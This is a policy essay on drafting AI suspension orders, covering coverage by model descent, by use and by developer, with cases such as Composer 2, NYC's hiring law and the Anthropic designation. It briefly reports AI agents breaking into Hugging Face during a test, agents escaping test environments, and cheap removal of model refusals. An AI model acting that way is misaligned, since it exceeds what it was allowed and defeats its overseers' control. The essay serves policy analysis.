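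California's Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Copies with less fine-tuning could have counted as derivatives of the original, as could copies combined with other software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the European and Californian thresholds are nearly equal, at 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations respectively. For an original model trained with ten times as many, the European threshold rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while the Californian threshold stays at 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original model's compute.

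Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. Perplexity did not publish its compute, but suppose its 40,000 examples averaged 2,500 tokens, or 100 million tokens in all. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so one pass takes 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 2.2 × 10^19 operations. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train the underlying model, and the Commission's threshold is a third of that, or 1.1 × 10^24. Perplexity would have needed about 50,000 times as much training to make a new model under the Commission's definition.

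| Modification | Estimated compute | Share of the original's compute | New under the one-third rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776, assuming 2,500 tokens per example | 2.2 × 10^19 | 0.0007% | No |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers, assuming 5,000 tokens per example and two passes | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.04% | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2, by Cursor's account | Unpublished | About 300% | Yes |

Composer 2 is a programming model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. A user soon noticed a label suggesting that it came from Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this, and an employee said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, which is about nine times the European threshold.

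Under the Commission's scheme, a company that modifies a model but stays below the threshold does not become a provider. This makes sense for documentation duties, because the original developer has already documented most of the model. A suspension order that used the same rule could leave nobody responsible for the modified model. A firm running a lightly fine-tuned version of Model A could say that the order names A and that its own model is different, while also denying that it has made a new model with duties of its own. A's developer could truthfully say that it doesn't control the copy.

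If a fine-tuned version counts as the suspended model, the suspension applies to it, but the order must still specify who has to stop it. SB 1047 sensibly would have required the original developer to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, since it could not shut down copies on other people's computers. A suspension order could require whoever runs a copy to stop it.

Crossing a compute line is also a poor reason to release a model from a suspension order. Suppose somebody continues training Model A with 40% of its original compute, mostly on more code. The result would count as a new model under the European rule, though it would probably be better than A at attacking software. At the prices used earlier for a large training run, reaching the European line, a third of A's 2 × 10^26 operations, would cost around $93 million, and reaching the California line would cost about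 $42 million. A large company might well pay that to put a valuable product outside an order. Compute lines are useful for deciding when a second company takes on duties of its own, but A's descendants should stay covered until tests show that they lack the dangerous ability.

The European fraction is also harder to apply when the original model's training compute is secret. A firm that cannot find out or estimate that compute uses a substitute threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. For Model A that would be 3.3 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold based on its actual compute. The same modification could therefore count as a new model or as the old one, depending on what Model A's developer had disclosed.

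### How provenance tests work

If a company denies that its model descends from A, testers can look for evidence in the models themselves. The most reliable methods compare weights. Two models trained from different random starting weights end up with weights that match no better than chance. Fine-tuning changes A's weights only slightly, so the resemblance remains. Testers can then measure the resemblance and calculate how likely it would be between unrelated models.

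Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang applied such tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with public weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They correctly identified every related pair, including those with heavily fine-tuned models. A second version of their test could trace separate parts of a model, and showed how Meta had cut down an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to start a 3-billion-parameter one. These results are encouraging for tracing compressed, fine-tuned and merged models, though a regulator would face harder cases than 21 models with known histories.

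Testers without access to a model's weights can only send it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that identifies one model as derived from another if their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models normally do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the test identified as derivatives were derivatives, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

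Those percentages would look worse in a search of the whole market, where derivatives of any one model are rare. Suppose officials screen 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from A, with a test that finds 85% of true derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag 85 derivatives and 99 unrelated models. Suspending all 184 would stop more unrelated models than derivatives, so when the test flags a model, officials should request the developer's records or weights.

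A's developer can help because it has information that outsiders lack, such as the sequence in which A was trained on its data. Models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. In another 2025 paper, Kuditipudi and colleagues used this tendency to check whether a suspect model's memorization followed the original developer's training sequence. They found overwhelming evidence of descent in all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. An order could require A's developer to keep the necessary records and run such a test when officials ask.

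Testing a distilled model's weights does not identify its teacher. A test on DeepSeek's Qwen 32B would correctly show that it came from Qwen but reveal nothing about R1. Testers have to look for the teacher's patterns in the student's answers instead. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues found that shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence of which teacher a student had, but that students did copy their teachers' grammatical patterns. Their method chooses from a list of candidate teachers. It was not designed to show that a model had no teacher, or one missing from the list.

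Even output in which a model identifies itself as another model proves little about whether it descends from that model. In late 2024, DeepSeek-V3's answers to users sometimes identified it as ChatGPT. That could mean that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or just that the web pages from which developers collect training text contain many of those answers.

### Undisclosed origins and the distillation advisory

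Companies have commercial reasons to hide a model's ancestry even without a suspension order, and outsiders have usually discovered hidden ancestry by luck. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama 3-V. Chinese researchers noticed that it could read characters from ancient bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as their own model, which they had trained for this task on unpublished scans. The students apologised and withdrew Llama 3-V.

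Other disputes have ended less clearly. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied the claim. The correlation means little until somebody shows how often unrelated models of similar design score as high. An official should ask for that figure before suspending a product.

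The US government now treats distillation as a security problem. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of "industrial-scale" distillation of American frontier models by companies based in China. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies linked it to six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Mullin's order names only DeepSeek, as CyberScoop points out, though the worries about distillation also apply to the other five.

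Most of the evidence for such campaigns comes from the companies whose models were targeted. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company can tell from account records that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but not which model, if any, that person later trained on them, or how much the answers contributed.

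If an order covered everything distilled from a suspended model, it could cover a very large number of models. An order against Claude could cover a Kimi model if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, and also Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi. Companies that had never dealt with Anthropic would be covered because of what another company did two steps earlier. But an order that left out distillation altogether would miss a model trained on attack code written by the suspended model.

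Suspending access to A stops people from collecting new answers, but they keep the ones they already have. At 5,000 tokens per example, a collection as large as the one DeepSeek used would contain about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 16 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. An order could forbid training on A's answers about the dangerous subject, including saved ones, and a company that broke this rule and hid its records would be committing concealment. Officials could also treat proven distillation as a reason to test the student model promptly, without suspending it first.

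### Descent and the test cases

The renamed twin is an exact copy, so any definition by descent covers it.

The hospital model is a fine-tuned version of A, and it would need an implausible amount of further training to count as new under either compute line. Its descent is easy to prove because hospitals keep records of what they install. The order should therefore cover it at first, but this need not mean switching it off overnight. If A's developer hosts the model, the developer can restrict it to the hospital's staff and watch for misuse while testers examine it. If the hospital has the weights on its own servers, the risk of theft is greater, and officials might reasonably allow only a few days to move patients' care to another tool. The order should stop covering the model if a test shows that it has lost A's ability.

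Descent is mainly useful here for helping officials decide which student models to test, since it doesn't show whether a student learned tax law or how to attack software. A's customer records may identify a few dozen accounts that collected large numbers of answers about software vulnerabilities, and testing a few dozen students is far more realistic than testing every small model in the world.

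Under wording like Mullin's removal duty, an agency might have to delete the whole transcription app because its maker used A, even if the maker could switch the app to another model the same day. If the order covered only the app's connection to A, the agency could keep the app after the switch. Any of the app's code that A had written would remain, and the agency could have a programmer review it.

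## Covering systems by what they are used for

A suspension order can forbid certain uses of AI and leave the models available for everything else. It might suspend autonomous hacking tools, which find and attack flaws in other people's computers without a person directing each step, or AI control of power grids. People could still use Model A to summarise contracts and mark homework, as long as nobody used it for a suspended purpose.

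The main advantage of a use-based order is that harmless uses continue. In June, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for every purpose, although the government said it was worried about software attacks and foreign intelligence services. A use-based order also applies to every model, so a customer cannot avoid it by switching to a rival's model.

Forbidden requests to a general model are hard to tell from permitted ones. A company's programmer and a thief who has stolen the company's code could both ask a model to fix flaws in the code. Anthropic says this is the kind of request that alarmed the government in June. In practice, an order against one use of a hosted general model therefore requires filtering the model, and the filter will block some permitted requests and allow some forbidden ones.

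Power grids are easier. A country has a limited number of grid operators, the energy regulator already knows them, and an inspector can visit a control room to see which software can operate the switches. (The order should still allow time for a handover, since an operator that has come to depend on the software may not have enough staff to run the grid by hand that night.)

A use-based order doesn't stop training, because nobody is using the model yet. It may not stop internal use either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, and OpenAI could have described that use as evaluation. The order also doesn't prevent a customer from switching to a forbidden use. Someone who bought access to Model A for tax advice can ask it for help with an attack a minute later. The developer may notice if it hosts the model, but probably nobody will if the customer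 has the weights.

### Intended, advertised, foreseeable and actual use

If an order covers "AI systems used for hacking", the drafter has to specify which kind of use counts.

Intended use is what the developer designed the system to do. The EU AI Act relies heavily on this idea and defines "intended purpose" by what the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider therefore has a lot of control over what counts as the intended purpose. If a suspension order used the same definition, a developer might try to avoid it by adding "not for hacking" to its terms of service.

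Advertised use is easier to check because anyone can read an advertisement. But a definition based on it misses systems whose sellers don't openly advertise what they are for, and may cover a fraudulent "AI hacker" that doesn't work.

Foreseeable use includes misuse that a sensible developer would expect. If a model can write attack code, defining coverage by foreseeable use is close to defining it by capability, because someone will predictably ask the model for such code. Actual use is what a particular person does with the system, and officials often learn of it only after it has caused damage.

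Suppose an order suspends AI systems for autonomous attacks on other people's computers. The table shows which products it would cover under each meaning.

| Use that counts | Model A, sold as a general assistant | A tool sold to companies for attacking their own networks as a test | A criminal's private attack program, built on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | No | No | Yes |
| Advertised | No | No | No |
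| Foreseeable | Yes, unless safeguards reliably prevent attacks | Yes, unless the tool checks who owns the network | Yes |
| Actual | Only for customers who carry out attacks | Only when a customer attacks somebody else's network | Yes, from the first attack |

A drafter can define what a system is "used for" differently for developers and users. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament and Council regulation amending the AI Act, does this in a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. A developer may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable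 and reproducible outcome". A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material. A developer therefore could not legally sell an image generator with useless filters, but a user could legally make landscapes with it.

The regulation's preamble adds that the ban should not prevent developers from building the technical ability to generate images. That is reasonable for pictures, which do most of their harm when people make and share them. An order against hacking that copied this approach would need a separate rule for internal use and would also have to deal with published weights. The EU counts an outcome as foreseeable only if it requires no "significant technical modification", so a developer who publishes weights could argue that fine-tuning away a model's refusals is significant, even when it costs under $200.

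### New York City's hiring law

Reclassification means describing a product or its use differently so that a rule no longer applies. It is the main way to avoid a use-based order because a firm can do it without retraining the model, reducing its compute or lowering its test scores.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made it easy for employers to avoid its requirements. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" has had to have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, and to post the results. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The law may therefore cover only one of two employers that rent the same program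 and use it to rank applicants.

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) examined how many employers complied. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found bias audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

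The researchers could not establish why the other employers had posted nothing. An employer might have used no such tool, never heard of the law, or decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might have been waiting for an auditor, or have kept an unfavourable audit private. The students might also have missed the page. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law. The 5% of employers that posted audits is therefore not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many should have posted one. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and they may use different tools from employers such as supermarket chains.

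Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This could mean that reclassification was common, or that those employers used no covered tool. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city, which is the effect a suspension order against a use is meant to have.

Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a law firm's article, explains that an employer can properly say the city's law on AI hiring tools does not cover it if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. A token human is not enough under the city's rules, so Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring software, slightly oversimplifies when she says that employers can avoid the law by claiming some human involvement, a view reported in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary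 Employers to Step Back* (2024). An employer that gives its managers the predominant role has lawfully redesigned its hiring, but one whose managers approve whatever the program ranks highest is concealing the use if it tells the city that it is not covered. Both employers would describe themselves in the same words, so an inspector would have to compare the rankings with the hiring decisions.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. In addition, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. The absence of complaints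 that the city reported in September 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city also had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The audit shows why employers had little to fear from the city, but not how many had wrongly decided that the law did not cover them.

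Wright and colleagues recommend taking most of this decision away from employers. The law could cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. A suspension order aimed at hacking could likewise cover any product that sends attacks to a computer without checking that the user is authorised to test it, whether the seller calls it a weapon or a training aid.

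### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act also lets companies make the first decision, but it requires them to leave a record. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, policing and the safety of electricity supply, and systems for those uses are normally "high-risk", with duties such as testing and human oversight. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk after all if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

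- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts job applications into a standard format could meet the first condition. One that ranks the applicants would generally be high-risk whatever its provider wrote, because the Act makes an exception for profiling, the automated evaluation of people's characteristics. New York's law has no similar rule. The profiling rule doesn't apply to software that controls a power grid, however, because that software has no need to evaluate people.

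The 2026 amendments left Article 6(3) unchanged. The European Commission had proposed exempting providers who used it from registering their systems in an EU database, but Parliament and the Council kept the requirement and simplified the form, according to the briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Before selling a system, providers must still write down their reasons for using Article 6(3), and national authorities can ask to see them. An authority can also overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

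Registration would have solved part of the problem in New York by letting researchers count the employers that had considered the law and decided it did not apply. But a provider that denies its system belongs in any of the eight areas registers nothing, so registration does not identify it. How providers will behave is also unknown, because the duties for these high-risk uses do not begin until 2 December 2027. The Commission's guidelines on classification are still in draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

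The amendments change how the Act treats power grids. Grid software is high-risk if its provider intends it as a "safety component", and the European Parliament and Council narrowed that term. It no longer covers software used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience or performance optimisation. However, the next paragraph of the regulation overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider could not exempt such a system by calling it an optimiser. A suspension order for power grids should use a similar test, because an engineer can investigate what happens when a program fails without relying on the provider's description of it.

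### Ford's passenger vans

Ford's Transit Connect vans show how long a dispute over use can last. The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on vehicles designed mainly to carry people. On a van valued at $15,000, the duty is $3,750 at the higher rate and $375 at the lower.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*, from 2009 to 2013 Ford imported cargo vans from Turkey with temporary rear seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. The seats were removed immediately after customs clearance, which turned the vans back into two-seat cargo vans. The government alleged that nobody ever used the seats to carry passengers or intended to. UPI (2024) reported that Ford imported more than 160,000 Transit Connects between April 2009 and August 2013.

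Judges disagreed about whether Ford's classification was correct. In 2017 the Court of International Trade accepted it, judging the vans by their condition on arrival. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2019, after considering how Ford intended the vans to be used. Ford agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million in a settlement that also covered claims that it had understated the value of some vehicles, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). It admitted no liability and strongly disagreed with the government's account, according to Business Today's *Ford to Pay US$365m in U.S. Import Tariff Evasion Case* (2024), and no court decided whether it owed a penalty.

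A software company could do something similar by selling a hacking tool that attacks only networks the customer has proved it owns, but letting the customer turn off this restriction during installation. An inspector who tests the tool as delivered would find it harmless. The order should therefore cover the product as customers run it, and officials should ask how many have turned the restriction off. They also need to be able to act on a provisional answer, because the dispute over Ford's vans lasted far longer than any temporary suspension would.

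### Exemptions for hospitals, defence and research

Exemptions also divide systems by use, but they do so to keep systems available. A government that suspends Model A might exempt hospitals because patients need care, defence because the armed forces must respond to attacks, and safety research because researchers need to find out whether the danger is real. Because each reason is respectable, a firm that wants to keep selling its product will look for a way to qualify for one of these exemptions.

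The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling had an exemption of this kind. After the ban took effect in the 1980s, Japan continued to catch whales under permits for scientific research, and the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's main Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research. The court assessed whether the programme's design, including the number of whales killed, was reasonable for its stated scientific aims, rather than what the whalers intended. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, while Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on its results.

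Officials could apply the same reasoning to AI. A laboratory testing whether Model A's new filter works may need to send the model a hundred thousand hostile requests, but it does not need to serve ten million customers a day. The exemption should therefore specify the tests, the people running them and the number of requests, and require the laboratory to report its results. Abolishing the exemption would be worse, because testers could not collect the evidence needed to lift the suspension.

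The scope of a defence exemption depends on whether it applies to a product or to an activity. The AI Act excludes systems only when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army contract doesn't exempt a product that is also on general sale. A suspension order could be narrower still and exempt only the work done under a particular contract.

"Hospital use" is also imprecise, because hospitals buy software for billing and advertising as well. The EU's ban on intimate images shows how a drafter can be more specific. Its preamble allows medical professionals to generate such images for diagnosis and treatment when the patient is unable to consent, for instance in an emergency. A suspension order could similarly exempt systems whose loss would interrupt patient care, until the hospital has had time to replace them.

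### The hospital model and the transcription app

An order against autonomous hacking would not cover the hospital model if coverage depended on intended, advertised or actual use, since staff use the model only for medical work. This is a good result if A's developer hosts the model, but if the hospital holds the weights, the order does nothing to stop a thief from copying them. A drafter worried about this should either define coverage by foreseeable use and require the hospital to secure the weights, or cover the model by descent.

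Whether a hospital system should be exempt can also depend on the purpose of the order. If the government suspends AI diagnosis because Model A has been missing tumours, the order should cover the hospital model, and a general exemption for hospitals would defeat the order's purpose.

A hacking order would not cover the transcription app on nearly any reading, so A's developer could keep serving it. The only doubt comes from reading the order to cover foreseeable uses, since a user could speak instructions to A. The app's maker can deal with this by checking that A returns only a transcript. A's developer should check too, because a seller of hacking tools could register as a transcription company to keep its access to A. If a supposed transcription app mostly receives computer code from A, the developer has good reason to suspend the account and ask questions.

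## Covering models by who develops them

A suspension order can cover models according to who developed them, regardless of what the models can do or what customers use them for. The government can name a company, as Homeland Security did with DeepSeek, or cover every developer above a certain size. An order that names a company requires evidence about that company and applies only to it. A size threshold also covers large developers the government has no complaint about.

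Both kinds are easy to apply on the first evening, because a company knows which products it sells and what it earned last year, and most customers know who supplies them. But neither a company's name nor its size shows which of its models are dangerous.

### Size tests in current laws and proposals

California's SB 53 has two tiers. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It counts as a large frontier developer, and must also publish a full safety framework, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. (A company's affiliates are its parent, its subsidiaries and other companies under the same control.)

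According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), New York's governor negotiated amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, and the act now uses the same revenue test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these two laws, Illinois's SB 315 and other state bills. The consensus is on publishing safety frameworks, a much milder requirement than stopping a model.

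The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Representative Trahan. The lowest again starts at 10^26 operations. A large developer has, with its affiliates, gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Officials could raise these thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

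Anthropic proposed its own framework in June 2026. It would cover any developer of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Start-ups avoid the heavier duties under SB 53 because they have little revenue, and under the FRONTIER Act because few have spent $1 billion in three years. Anthropic's framework covers them only if they meet one of its two tests. But the three proposals treat less typical companies differently. Suppose four developers have each trained a model large enough to count, and each developer's yearly figures have stayed the same for three years.

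| Developer | Large under SB 53? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up that earns $10 million and spends $200 million on AI | No | No | No |
| A research lab that earns nothing and spends $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| A mid-sized developer that earns $100 million from AI and spends $400 million | No | Yes | No |
| A supermarket chain that earns $50 billion from groceries and spends $200 million on AI | Yes | No | No |

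The most worrying omission is a research lab with no product to sell, because it could still have the world's most capable model. Anthropic's framework covers such a lab because meeting either the revenue test or the spending test is enough, while the FRONTIER Act requires both. SB 53 also has a delay, since a developer whose sales jump in February does not count as large until the following January.

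### The case for regulating firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample trigger is spending $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. They expect such laws to apply to five to ten American firms.

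They argue, in part, that triggers based on training compute or dangerous abilities work badly, for much the same reasons that both are awkward in a suspension order.

Some dangers don't belong to any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model from the same developer that has such information. Assessing each model separately could miss the danger.

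They compare AI with banking and medicines. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, because its developer can change the safeguards at any time and has to keep watching for new attacks.

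Spending is also easier for a legislature to follow than training techniques, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A high spending threshold exempts small firms and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of developers.

This is a good argument for supervision, though the threshold would need to be set carefully. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and do not claim that their approach should replace all others. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and *Trust but Verify* lists him as now working at OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would cover.

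### Why a suspension is different

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI law should, for now, mainly help the public and the government understand the risks. A regulator can reasonably ask every large developer for information before it knows which one has a problem. But an official who suspends a model should already have some evidence of danger, and that evidence usually concerns a particular model.

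Wrongly covering a company also costs far more under a suspension order than under SB 53. A company wrongly covered by SB 53 has to write documents, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. A company with exactly $500 million in yearly revenue, all of it from AI products, would lose about $62 million in sales if an order stopped those products for 45 days. Its customers would also lose harmless products. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but under an order against all of Anthropic's models they would have had to find another supplier.

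Exempting start-ups from paperwork they cannot afford makes sense, but exempting them from a suspension order makes much less sense when one has trained a model that can attack hospitals' computers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this mistake because its emergency orders could apply to a frontier model from a developer of any size. However, only very large developers would have to retain an outside verifier, which would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Officials would therefore be less likely to learn of a dangerous model developed by a smaller company.

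The argument for regulating firms supports a suspension when the danger comes from how a company operates. In 1996 the airline ValuJet stopped flying for about three months under an agreement with the US aviation regulator, after a crash killed 110 people and inspectors found serious failings in its maintenance. Other airlines kept flying the same type of aircraft. Similarly, an AI developer might be unable to keep its agents within their test environments, whichever model they ran on. Suspending one model would help little, since the developer could run the next test with another. An order could instead stop all of that developer's agent tests until it had fixed the problem, without suspending unrelated services such as translation.

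### The designation of Anthropic

The Department of War's action against Anthropic in 2026 is the main American example of an order against a named AI developer. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded on social media on 27 February, and formal letters followed in March.

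Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk. The designation letters covered all of Anthropic's affiliates and products, not just Claude. They applied only to defence procurement, a much narrower scope than in Hegseth's earlier post.

| Action | What it stopped | What the courts decided |
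|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Unlawful |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between Anthropic and companies that supply the military | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Letter under a defence procurement statute, section 3252 | Anthropic's products in the department's national security systems | Unlawful |
| Letter under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Anthropic's products in the department's procurement and contract work | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

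Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In her ruling of 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning that. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings its users cannot inspect. The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

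Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Some of her evidence is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written its risk assessment told Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The breadth of the response also suggests retaliation. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude immediately, although the dispute was about weapons and surveillance.

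On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, so it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

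The two courts could reach different results about the designations because the statutes differ, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would also qualify for designation.

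The majority's best practical argument was that the department could drop Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing each use of Claude separately. If a supplier might tamper with its products, checking them one by one is slow and may miss something. But an order covering a whole company also lets an official punish that company without showing that any of its products is dangerous. A suspension order against a developer should therefore have to state what that developer does that its competitors do not, and why an order against one model would not be enough. Section 3252 already requires officials to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures they considered, and Lin found no such discussion in Hegseth's letters.

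Ball was among those who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. His support is consistent with his paper's $1 billion threshold, which applies to every company that crosses it, so an official cannot use it to single out a critic.

### Escape by restructuring

Suppose an order requires only that Company X, the developer of Model A, stop offering AI models. X could respond by restructuring its business without changing A.

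A developer covered by a suspension order could have a subsidiary release the model. The law usually treats a subsidiary as a separate company, which long left a gap in US export controls. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply, but the restrictions did not automatically extend to those organisations' subsidiaries. In September 2025 Commerce extended them to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended this rule for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China.

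X could pay a contractor to run the training and then say that the contractor developed the model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both address this by covering a company that "initiated" the training as well as one that carried it out. An order should do the same and specify whether the contractor must stop too.

A licence would let a reseller offer A under its own brand. A licence can also be part of a larger transfer. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI developer, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection continued as a separate company. An order against Inflection would not have named Microsoft, which had not bought the company and was not obviously its successor. Britain's competition regulator looked at what had been transferred and treated the deal as a merger.

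X could also sell A's weights outright. When US restrictions cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, it sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, and Honor was soon dealing with American suppliers again. If the seller really gives up control, the sale is lawful redesign. A sale would solve the problem if the government distrusts the seller, but it wouldn't make a dangerous model any safer.

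The last option is to move A into a new company with the same shareholders. Only the legal owner changes, so an order that allows this is badly drafted. X is concealing its control if it tells officials that the new company is independent while still directing its work.

### The Kaspersky and TikTok wording

Two US measures from 2024 deal with most of these moves, in different ways. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred the US arm of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, along with its affiliates, subsidiaries and parent companies, from supplying security software to Americans. The ban covered software that Kaspersky had designed, developed, made or supplied "in whole or in part", including when it was built into products sold under other brands. It exempted some purely informational services, such as training, so an order against a named company need not stop everything it sells.

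In September 2024 Kaspersky transferred about a million American customers to UltraAV, an antivirus program from an American company. Many found that UltraAV had replaced Kaspersky on their computers without their asking. The ban did not cover the transfer because Kaspersky transferred only its customers, not its software.

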